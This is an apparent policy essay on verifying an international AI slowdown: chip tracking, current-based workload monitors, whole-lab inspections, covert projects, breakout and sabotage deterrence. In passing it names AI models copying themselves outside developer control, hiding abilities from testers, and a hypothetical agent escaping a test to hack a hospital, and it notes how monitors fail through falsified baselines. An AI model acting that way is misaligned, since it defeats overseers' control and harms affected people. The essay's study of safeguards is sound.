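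A more immediate problem with MIRI's draft is that its limits mostly cover training. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once existing models could do a large part of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people used them. AI agents already do a substantial part of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so an agreement signed now would need something like the nine-month delay as well as a limit on new training runs. Inspectors would also have to find out what companies were using their models for.

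## Could a secret project outrun the agreement?

Any limit on AI development covers only the computing that inspectors know about. A government could cheat by keeping its declared data centres within the rules while running a covert project on hidden chips. It could also obey every rule for years, then leave the agreement and put all its chips to work at once. Arms-control specialists call this breakout, and inspections do much less to prevent it than to prevent covert projects.

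### What inspectors can find out

To verify compliance, inspectors count the chips, find the data centres that hold them, check what the chips are running, keep track of the people who could staff a secret project, and protect anyone who reports one.

New chips are the easiest to count, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. The auditors that Plan A would place there could follow each new chip to its data centre. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also advises governments to track chips rather than data centres, since many data centres never train AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar with nuclear material. Panda (2026) explains in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the agency's main task is to notice in time if a country diverts enough civilian material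 to make a weapon.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. These chips evaded American export controls, which China had no reason to help enforce. Joint inspectors would have an easier job if China wanted the agreement to work, but they couldn't locate every chip from sales records.

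A big data centre is hard to hide because it can use as much electricity as a whole power plant produces, and satellites can see it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also lists customs data and records of large payments among the methods that don't require access to the site. All of these methods are less effective for small sites. Physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them.

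Chips could also report their own location. Nvidia plans to require location checks from some cloud companies outside the United States, but it hasn't given a start date, and the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be accurate enough to catch smugglers, which is the use that CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses, but it wouldn't show whether a chip was in the building its owner had declared.

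It is much harder to tell what a chip is doing, and the nuclear comparison does not apply here. Reactor fuel needs a lot more processing before it can go into a bomb, but a chip that answers customers' questions in the morning can train a new model in the afternoon. Inspectors have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference.

One way to detect forbidden training is to measure the electric current a chip draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current while a chip was idle, training or doing inference, then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted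 work, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, monitoring 100,000 chips separately in a data centre would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on them. The monitor also relies on comparison with a recording of permitted work. If that recording is falsified, the monitor can miss training without any sign that something is wrong, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording process.

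Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of a company's declared jobs on their own machines and compare the results. If a share x of the jobs is false and inspectors recheck n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − x)^n.

If 1 percent of the jobs are false, 300 checks will catch at least one 95 percent of the time. But passing these checks shows only that the company did the work it declared. It may have done other work, so inspectors also have to account for the time and capacity that the declared jobs did not use.

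Cryptographic proofs leave the same gap. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method by which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with pacing rules, but they don't show what else the company's chips are doing.

Much of this work is about verifying inference. That is enough during a complete halt on training, because inspectors only need to confirm that nobody is training. Once Plan A let training resume, inspectors would have to check how much training each company did and what kind. *AI 2040* proposes to verify inference first and training afterwards. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) says training is arguably harder to verify and warns against putting most of the money and political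 effort into inference alone.

People can reveal a secret project that instruments miss. Inspectors could interview AI researchers and notice if many of the best ones disappeared from public view. If 500 people know about a covert project and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 92 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and only 50 people know, the chance falls to 22 percent. It could be even lower in a country that imprisons people for reporting to foreigners, so inspectors would need a private way to hear from employees, and governments would have to offer those employees safety abroad.

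### Inspectors now, or better equipment first?

A company's staff already know what its chips are doing, so the simplest check is to let inspectors see what the staff see. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) calls this whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could also question employees and examine the hardware, but they couldn't operate anything. AI systems would help them search the records for possible violations.

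Most companies already keep these records, so governments could set this up quickly. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were capability research. They could also enforce rules they couldn't check by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on their own or a ban on agents starting training runs.

The opposing view is that neither government would open its companies this far. Each would insist on equipment that checks compliance without exposing secrets, and engineers would need years to secure that equipment against a hostile state. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website likewise warns that current remote monitoring probably has security holes that would let chip owners bypass it.

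An AI Frontiers essay argues that the companies' secrets leak anyway. Employees move between rivals and share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies can bribe employees or hack their computers. The essay also notes that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's military bases for more than two decades.

The warhead comparison is weaker than it looks, because an inspector who reads an AI company's code may well learn how to build its next model, whereas counting warheads doesn't teach anyone how to build one. This risk matters a great deal in a short pause if the leader wants to still be ahead when it ends, but little under Plan A, which would make companies publish their research anyway.

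Even full access wouldn't give exact answers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen, who both co-wrote *AI 2040*, describe a way to audit how a company divides its compute. The company logs every job, sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. They conclude that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

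If the 6 percent error is a share of all the company's compute, it is tolerable when the rules allow 20 percent for capability research. But when they allow only 5 percent, as in one of the AI Futures Project's options for the United States, a company could use more than twice the permitted amount undetected. A regulator with that error should therefore avoid rules that depend on a difference of 5 percent.

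Human inspectors are probably enough to begin a halt, because it is easy to check that a data centre is idle. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by the LessWrong user David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification equipment would let the data centres turn back on. It may therefore affect how much a slowdown costs rather than whether one is possible, and governments will accept a slowdown much more readily if their data centres can keep earning money.

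Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment for Plan A to take a year or two to prepare. Work so far is small in scale. Amodo, a hardware company, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that reruns computations on a single rack of chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes a much larger project, in which CAISI and the industry would organise the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

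*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary and notes that the methods vary in maturity. Combining them makes sense if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 70 percent chance of catching a violation would together have a 97 percent chance, well above the detection rates that deterred cheating in the earlier examples. But methods that all rely on the same tampered records could fail together.

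### How fast could a hidden project move?

The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade for a secret project assumes that a government has hidden the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors can't trace. Such a project would be slow because research needs compute. In the scenario, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The project therefore has one two-hundredth of the world's research compute. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The time it takes with C times as much compute is then

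T = T₀/C^0.7,

where T₀ is the time it took before, because 10^0.7 is about 5. By this rule, an explosion that would take all the world's research chips a year would take the covert project about 40 years. The project could go faster by using the methods that other companies publish under Plan A.

The same rule gives a rough idea of what happens if the inspectors do worse. The table starts from the scenario's ten years for the covert project. The last column assumes, for illustration, that inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding the project each year.

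| What the covert project has | Compute, compared with the scenario | Years needed | Chance of detection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100-equivalents, as in the scenario | 1 | 10 | 89% |
| Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 84% |
| Epoch AI's high estimate, 1.6 million | 3.2 | 4.4 | 63% |
| A third of China's compute instead of 1.5 percent | 22 | 1.2 | 23% |

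Chips smuggled in by 2025 would therefore shorten the decade without making the agreement hopeless. The scenario in the last row would make it hopeless, because a government could go from hiding its chips to superintelligence in 14 months. But if 500,000 H100-equivalents are 1.5 percent of China's stock, a third of that stock is about 11 million, which would use several gigawatts. The chance that satellites and electricity records would reveal a project that large should be well above 20 percent.

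Ten years is also a rough starting point. The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, calls its model of covert projects a best guess. Team members had different intuitions about it and remain very uncertain. An agreement should therefore be designed to avoid disaster even if the true figure is five years.

Fear of a covert project can do harm even if there isn't one. Panda notes that fear of a Soviet first strike never really stopped driving American planning. If inspectors find 20,000 chips missing, officials have to decide whether the cause is a clerical error or a rival's secret effort to build superintelligence. A government that always assumes the worst will soon leave the agreement. The two sides would benefit from agreeing in advance how many missing chips warrant a question, a surprise inspection or sanctions.

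### Breakout and "dry tinder"

A government could break out of the agreement using data centres it had built legally, without hiding anything beforehand. Under Plan A, these data centres would be enormous. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson compares them to dry tinder piled up in a city with a fire outside the gates.

Under the AI Futures Project's rule, the hundredfold growth in compute by 2033 would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster, shortening a year-long explosion to about two weeks. The second hundredfold increase, by 2040, would bring the total speedup to about 600 times, so the same explosion could finish in less than a day.

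Besides compute, a country that broke the agreement could draw on every published algorithm that the governments had banned as too dangerous. More companies and countries would have enough chips and knowledge to try building superintelligence, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

These speeds depend heavily on the rule relating compute to speed. If ten times the compute only doubled the speed, a one-year explosion would take about three months in 2033 and three weeks in 2040. Three weeks would still be very fast, but governments could at least meet and respond, whereas in less than a day they probably couldn't even agree on what had happened.

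The danger of stockpiling compute also depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Davidson points out that if an ordinary race was already 99 percent likely to end in extinction, a faster one can't be much worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, stockpiling compute could cause the explosion the agreement was meant to prevent. People who are moderately worried about AI therefore have more reason to object to Plan A's data centres than people who think extinction is almost certain.

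### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Mutually assured compute destruction, the AI Futures Project's proposed remedy, depends on each country being willing to destroy the other's new data centres. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If China found the United States cheating, it would disable the American chips by stopping the messages, and then destroy the data centres.

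The threat has to work quickly. If an intelligence explosion takes days, inspectors who need a week to confirm a violation will be too late. The cheating country could use the time to copy its new models and methods to other machines, disable the shutdown mechanism or send troops to defend the buildings. Davidson suggests banning each country's military from the area around its own data centres. He also wants AI systems everywhere to refuse to search for weaknesses in the verification equipment, but the engineers who maintain that equipment will need AI help to find those weaknesses.

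If its data centres were destroyed, the cheating country could rebuild them if it still had its chip factories, and could rebuild the factories if it still had its robots. Plan A therefore puts the rival in a position to destroy the factories and robots too, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

The name recalls mutually assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power attacks because the other would strike back. Davidson argues that the comparison counts against the plan, because the same fear of retaliation could stop China from destroying American data centres. The United States would destroy China's in response, so China might prefer to keep its economy and join the race.

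The division of compute makes this worse for China. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Each country keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The United States has 80 percent of these stored chips and China has 8 percent. If both sides carried out the threat, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

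The threat is therefore more credible coming from the United States, which would come out of the destruction further ahead. But that advantage might tempt Washington to find a violation where there was none. If the threat failed and both countries raced, China would be in a much stronger position than today, because Plan A would have helped it catch up in chips and algorithms. Davidson worries that a Chinese victory could lead to a single global dictator.

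A third power would complicate things further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the chips in the others in an emergency.

Both governments would carry out the threat only if they still believed that a fast intelligence explosion was worse than losing most of their economies. A change of president or corporate lobbying could weaken their commitment. Davidson recalls that Nvidia persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against destroying the physical economy to be orders of magnitude greater. He suggests that very reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but one false alarm could wreck the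 world economy, and people would have to trust AI systems with this decision before they had finished learning how to align them.

Stopping the encrypted messages is the most credible part of the threat. A government could switch off its rival's chips for a few days on evidence too weak to justify bombing, then switch them back on if the suspicion proved wrong. It would still face retaliation, but a president could accept a lost week of computing. The arrangement works only if the country that owns the chips can't remove the switch, so it requires hardware research that whole-lab inspections don't.

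Davidson proposes instead to stop building chips and factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that agreement collapsed, a race would start with about as much compute as before. The AI Futures Project agrees in its follow-up that a version of Plan A that relied mainly on limiting compute would address his concern and be easier to enforce.

It has drawbacks, however. Larger models that reason in readable text are probably easier to oversee than smaller ones that get their abilities from internal reasoning people can't read. Unlike a data centre, a better algorithm can also be leaked and copied, so each advance in the permitted projects might bring a covert project closer to success. Davidson thinks companies could reduce this risk with better security and with algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips.

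He isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments can still build more data centres later if they find the software route too dangerous. But if they build the data centres first and then find that they can't verify what happens inside them, they would have to persuade their citizens to tear down the most valuable things they own.

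## Would the United States and China agree?

At the start of December 2026, neither government had publicly proposed limiting how fast AI develops. President Trump opposed strong regulation. President Xi Jinping wanted more talks on AI and joint action against its misuse, neither of which requires anyone to slow down.

### What Washington wants

In early September, Trump called fears of AI a hoax. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that his Department of Justice would keep watch over it, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Two days later, hours before meeting Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. He presumably meant that he would leave the rules alone rather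 than freeze AI at its present level.

By November Trump sounded less dismissive. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

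Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence", and the White House says Xi agreed to use the term too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. So a report that the two leaders discussed superintelligence doesn't show that they discussed systems far more capable than any human.

Other officials share Trump's condition about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants AI companies held accountable for what they build but also wants them to stay ahead. He said in November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies can regulate themselves.

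Congress could also obstruct a deal that Trump wanted. Members of both parties were pressing for a tougher policy on China in November, when a senator introduced a bill to revoke its normal trade status. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump could make an agreement without the Senate, but Chinese negotiators know that the next president could leave it as easily as Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

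### What Beijing wants

Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" and that AI must stay under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said afterwards that both leaders wanted to make good use of their AI talks (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

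China is also preparing domestic AI rules. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could make an agreement easier to carry out, because Chinese regulators would already be examining the companies it covered. But they would not limit the pace of development unless the law required it.

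The clearest sign of official worry came that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Party journals can air a concern long before the leadership acts on it, but the essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials regard loss of control as an American fantasy.

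### What the talks have produced

The UN debate in September ended any early hope of a worldwide scheme with American support. Secretary-General António Guterres cited a new UN scientific report on the risk of losing control of AI and called for conditions that would allow "the responsible pacing of AI" (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Trump rejected the idea less than an hour later. Amodei and Altman went to the UN that week to ask for oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*), but they could do little to change the politics of the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any binding measure.

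Talks between the two governments have gone further. At a summit in May they agreed to start a dialogue on AI, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the first session was expected before Xi's visit. After that visit they announced a channel for handling AI incidents, an AI dialogue in November and a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump had refused global controls four days before the announcement, so he evidently objects less to a bilateral arrangement than to a global one.

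According to Bessent, the leaders agreed at the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" but gives no details of them, and a finance site's summary is weak evidence for such an important claim.

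Some analysts think Beijing is content to keep talking. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, who says Xi's goal was to drag things out. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says China has learned to keep its promises step by step rather than all at once. China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026, but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. That habit would suit an AI agreement divided into small stages that both sides complete together, but it would be a serious problem if the United States had to stop first and trust China to follow.

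### The country in second place

The simplest agreement to describe is a freeze, in which everyone stops where they are. This is a poor offer to China, because the United States would be ahead when the freeze began and still ahead if it later collapsed and the race restarted.

The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear materials, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. From the Soviet point of view, the plan would have stopped Soviet scientists from learning to build a bomb while the Americans kept their bombs and their knowledge. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. China later made a similar choice. It refused to sign the 1963 treaty banning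 most nuclear tests, tested its first bomb the next year, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power.

An example with invented numbers shows what a deal would have to offer each government. Suppose each values winning the race at 100, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Without a catastrophe, the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning and China has a 30 percent chance. In the third row, American restrictions have cut China's chance to 20 percent.

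| Outcome | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Race with a 10% risk of catastrophe | 63 | 27 |
| Race with a 40% risk of catastrophe | 42 | 18 |
| Race with a 10% risk, China held back | 72 | 18 |
| Freeze with the United States ahead | 80 | 20 |
| Deal that lets China draw level | 50 | 50 |

At a 10 percent risk, China prefers racing to a freeze, and the United States prefers racing to a deal that lets China draw level. But both would accept a compromise worth between 27 and 37 to China, with the rest of the 100 going to the United States. That range is 10 points wide because a race would destroy 10 points of value on average. At a 40 percent risk, both would accept any deal worth between 18 and 58 to China, including both deals in the table. So persuading both governments that the danger is real does more to help them agree than cleverly drafting the terms.

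However, the two governments may disagree about who is winning. If Chinese leaders put their chance of winning at 45 percent instead of 30, they would want a deal worth at least 40.5 at the lower risk, which is more than the United States would give. Such a mistake is easy to make because both sides keep their best models secret.

A compromise would also require benefits that the two countries could divide. The United States could let Chinese companies close part of the gap before both sides stop, sell China more chips for running AI models for customers, or share the profits from AI. Plan A does some of this by making the leading companies publish their research. Xi might instead ask for concessions on Taiwan, which he raised at both autumn summits, but many American politicians would rather have no deal than make such concessions.

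The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that a country can accept second place for a while. Japan agreed to three tons of battleship for every five that the United States and Britain each had, and in return the other two promised not to fortify more bases in much of the Pacific. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. They had lasted about fourteen years, longer than the eleven years between the deal and superintelligence in Plan A.

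### Is "pacing" a way to contain China?

In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published by the state-run Global Times, several Chinese critics say that the American companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one both want to preserve American dominance, and are really arguing about how to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will want everybody else to slow down, and predicts that no company will itself slow down.

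The critics have evidence for the first part. In a September essay, Amodei asked Washington to tighten chip export controls and to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. A Chinese official who reads that alongside a call for restraint could reasonably conclude that the restraint is meant mostly for China. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded to talk of a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

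Ma's prediction did badly. OpenAI paused its most capable models four days after the article appeared, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. He could correctly answer that neither company is known to have lost its place by pausing.

An official who shares this suspicion will discount any warning from an American company, even a sincere one. Warnings from Chinese scientists, or an essay in Qiushi, don't raise the same suspicion. The United States could also make its own case more believable by accepting limits first, as Lifland and Kokotajlo recommend.

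Asia Times reported in July that some Chinese commentators also saw American interest in AI talks as a sign of weakness. They thought Washington feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. If Chinese leaders believe this, they may wait for better terms next year.

### Throttling in exchange for pacing

Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the United States should be ready to throttle China's AI development, and should use that threat to get an agreement under which both countries slow down. Restricting chips is the obvious way to do this, since Chinese developers still want American chips and the United States can press its allies to withhold the machines that make them.

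The threat works in the example above. When American restrictions cut China's chance of winning to 20 percent, racing is worth only 18 to China, and even a freeze in second place is better. However, the range of deals that both sides would accept moves from 27–37 to 18–28 and stays 10 points wide. The United States gets better terms, but the two sides together have no more to gain from agreeing. The restrictions also make racing more attractive to the United States, which might then decide that it doesn't need a deal.

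The United States has already imposed many of the chip restrictions it could threaten China with. A rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Commerce Department has moved to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in overseas data centres. The United States can bargain with these restrictions only if it is willing to lift them. But once it does, China will have the chips, and the United States will have to threaten to take away something else. It would be safer to relax the rules in stages as inspectors confirm that China is complying.

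China also has ways to resist. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. He thinks it is many years behind. If he is right, the American threat will stay strong for years, but every new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to replace American suppliers. Beijing can also retaliate by cutting off rare-earth minerals, which American manufacturers need. It has already carried out this threat once, and shipments were still far below their earlier level in November.

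China must also believe that the United States will enforce the chip controls if China refuses and lift them if it agrees. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and predicts something in between. The threat would be weak if the controls were only half enforced and Washington might trade them away for soybean purchases. The offer to lift them would also be weak if Congress wouldn't let the president do it. The resignation in November of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an ally of Trump, may have made the threat more believable by weakening the main lobby against chip controls.

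The strongest argument for the proposal is that the alternatives to a threat are also difficult. Chinese leaders won't accept permanent second place out of goodwill, and American leaders have shown no interest in letting China catch up. But if Chinese leaders see throttling as proof that pacing was always meant to contain China, the threat could destroy the trust that the agreement needs.

### Deterrence by sabotage

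In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence has good reason to sabotage the project, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeds, or get everyone else killed if it loses control of its system.

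Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for a standoff in which states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. A state would begin by spying on its rival's project. It might then sabotage training secretly, through hackers or bribed employees, and go on to open cyberattacks against data centres and power plants. The last resort would be to bomb the data centres. If every government expects this response, none should try to seize dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, and they recommend making the threats clear and building data centres far from cities.

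This kind of deterrence could lead to a deal. China is in a weak bargaining position because it is behind, but a country that is behind in building AI can still be good at sabotaging a rival's projects. If China could stop the United States from winning, the 63 points that the United States expected from racing would shrink, and it would have less to lose by compromising. Both governments would also want to know which projects the other considered intolerable. They would soon be discussing limits and inspections, at least to reduce the risk of being attacked by mistake.

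It could as easily lead to a war, because nobody has defined what a bid for dominance looks like. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project a year from superintelligence may look much like one five years away, and both look like an ordinary business. If every three months there were a 2 percent chance that one side mistook normal research for a final push to superintelligence and attacked, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within five years would be 33 percent.

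Sabotage may also fail to stop the project, because the victim keeps its researchers and their methods, and probably has a copy of its best model elsewhere. It would then have a strong reason to hide its next project, which would make later inspections harder. A leader that expects an attack might even speed up to finish before it comes. Deterrence by sabotage therefore seems more useful as pressure towards an agreement than as a substitute for one, since without an agreed limit and a way to check compliance, each government would have to guess where the limit is and whether the other has crossed it.

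### How well does nuclear arms control fit?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, while they were still enemies. They didn't need to trust each other much, but they had several advantages that the United States and China lack.

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces. The SALT I agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missile launchers and the United States 1,054, which the Americans could accept because they led in other ways, such as fitting several warheads to one missile. China and the United States could try similar trades between chips, electricity and access to models, but first they would have to agree on how much each is worth.

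The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so their first nuclear arms agreements didn't require either country to let inspectors in. Inspectors can count chips, but it is much harder to tell what the chips are being used for.

Small violations of nuclear arms treaties also mattered less. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so hiding a hundred more would not have let either country win a nuclear war. But a small lead in AI might be decisive if an intelligence explosion multiplied it.

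The negotiators of the 1972 limits also had time. Their talks took about two and a half years, during which the basic design of a missile hardly changed. Talks of that length starting now would end in mid-2029, after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. Unlike warheads, AI is also sold to the public, so a limit on it would affect some of the most valuable companies in the world, which have lobbyists.

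Fear also helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach agreements. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war, and within ten months they had set up a hotline and signed the partial test ban. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed experts, but they have not yet frightened any government as much as the missile crisis did.

AI should be easier to limit by treaty than nuclear weapons in one important respect. Kokotajlo pointed out to 80,000 Hours that a country developing AI is in more danger from its own AI than from its own warheads. American missiles mainly endangered Russians, so the ideal treaty for Washington would have removed every Soviet warhead and kept every American one. But a misaligned American superintelligence would endanger Americans first. A government that understood this would want limits on its own companies even if it could secretly escape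 them, and would have much less reason to cheat.

Kokotajlo's point is strongest for governments that already think they could lose control. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax has the same reason to cheat on an AI agreement as on any other. A government could also believe in the danger but think that only its rival is careless enough to cause a disaster. Beliefs can change quickly, though. In about two months, Trump went from dismissing the risk to saying that it needed careful management, without a disaster prompting the change.

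### Agreements that need less trust

The incident channel announced in September is the most developed of the narrower options. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in Shanghai and breaks into an American hospital's computers. American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese army. Chinese officials could use the channel to explain what had happened, identify the model and help the hospital stop it. Both governments would benefit, even if they distrust each other and are racing.

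However, the channel works only if somebody answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. A useful agreement would specify who must answer, how soon, and which facts they have to share. It would also need to cover incidents the other side hasn't noticed yet, since those are the ones a government will most want to hide.

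The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions requires even less, since neither country has to reveal anything. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version extends this to all major military action. But neither country can check that the other is complying, because the same drone could wait for a human order one day and attack without one the next. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's refusal earlier in 2026 to rule out autonomous weapons in its contract with Anthropic.

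The two governments could also cooperate against dangers that neither wants, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus or criminals stealing a powerful model. Amodei would begin with bans on such uses. These bans are easier to agree on because they don't slow the AI race, but that also means they don't give any extra time for safety work.

An agreement on shared warning signs would come closest to a slowdown. The two governments would agree now on a list of events that neither could dismiss as routine. The list might include a model that copies itself outside its developer's control, a model that deliberately hides its abilities from testers, or a company whose AI systems do nearly all of its research. If one of these happened, the two sides would have to meet within days and consider a joint pause. Scientists from both countries could write most of the list without seeing anyone's secret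 models.

Like a company's warning, a government's report would reveal something about how advanced its developers are, so the agreement could require governments to disclose only which sign had appeared. It would still depend on honesty about events inside private companies. But if officials settled in advance what counts as an emergency, they wouldn't have to argue about it during one.

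## How do the expected outcomes of the plans compare?

In a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans", Lifland estimated how each plan in *AI 2040* would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto (2026) lists his estimates in *What Is AI 2040?* beside the authors' odds that each plan will happen.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of AI takeover | Chance of a "great future" | Chance the plan happens |
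|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: hold China back | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

The last column gives the range across five of the six authors, and the other figures are Lifland's medians. In C+, regulation slows the American companies by at least two months. In C, there is no such regulation, but the leading company still slows down by at least a month. Plan S, the shutdown, has no row, although the supplement lists it first among the plans that might compete with Plan A. The chance of a great future is always lower than the chance of avoiding a takeover, because people could keep control of AI and still end up under a dictator.

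### How the authors reached these numbers

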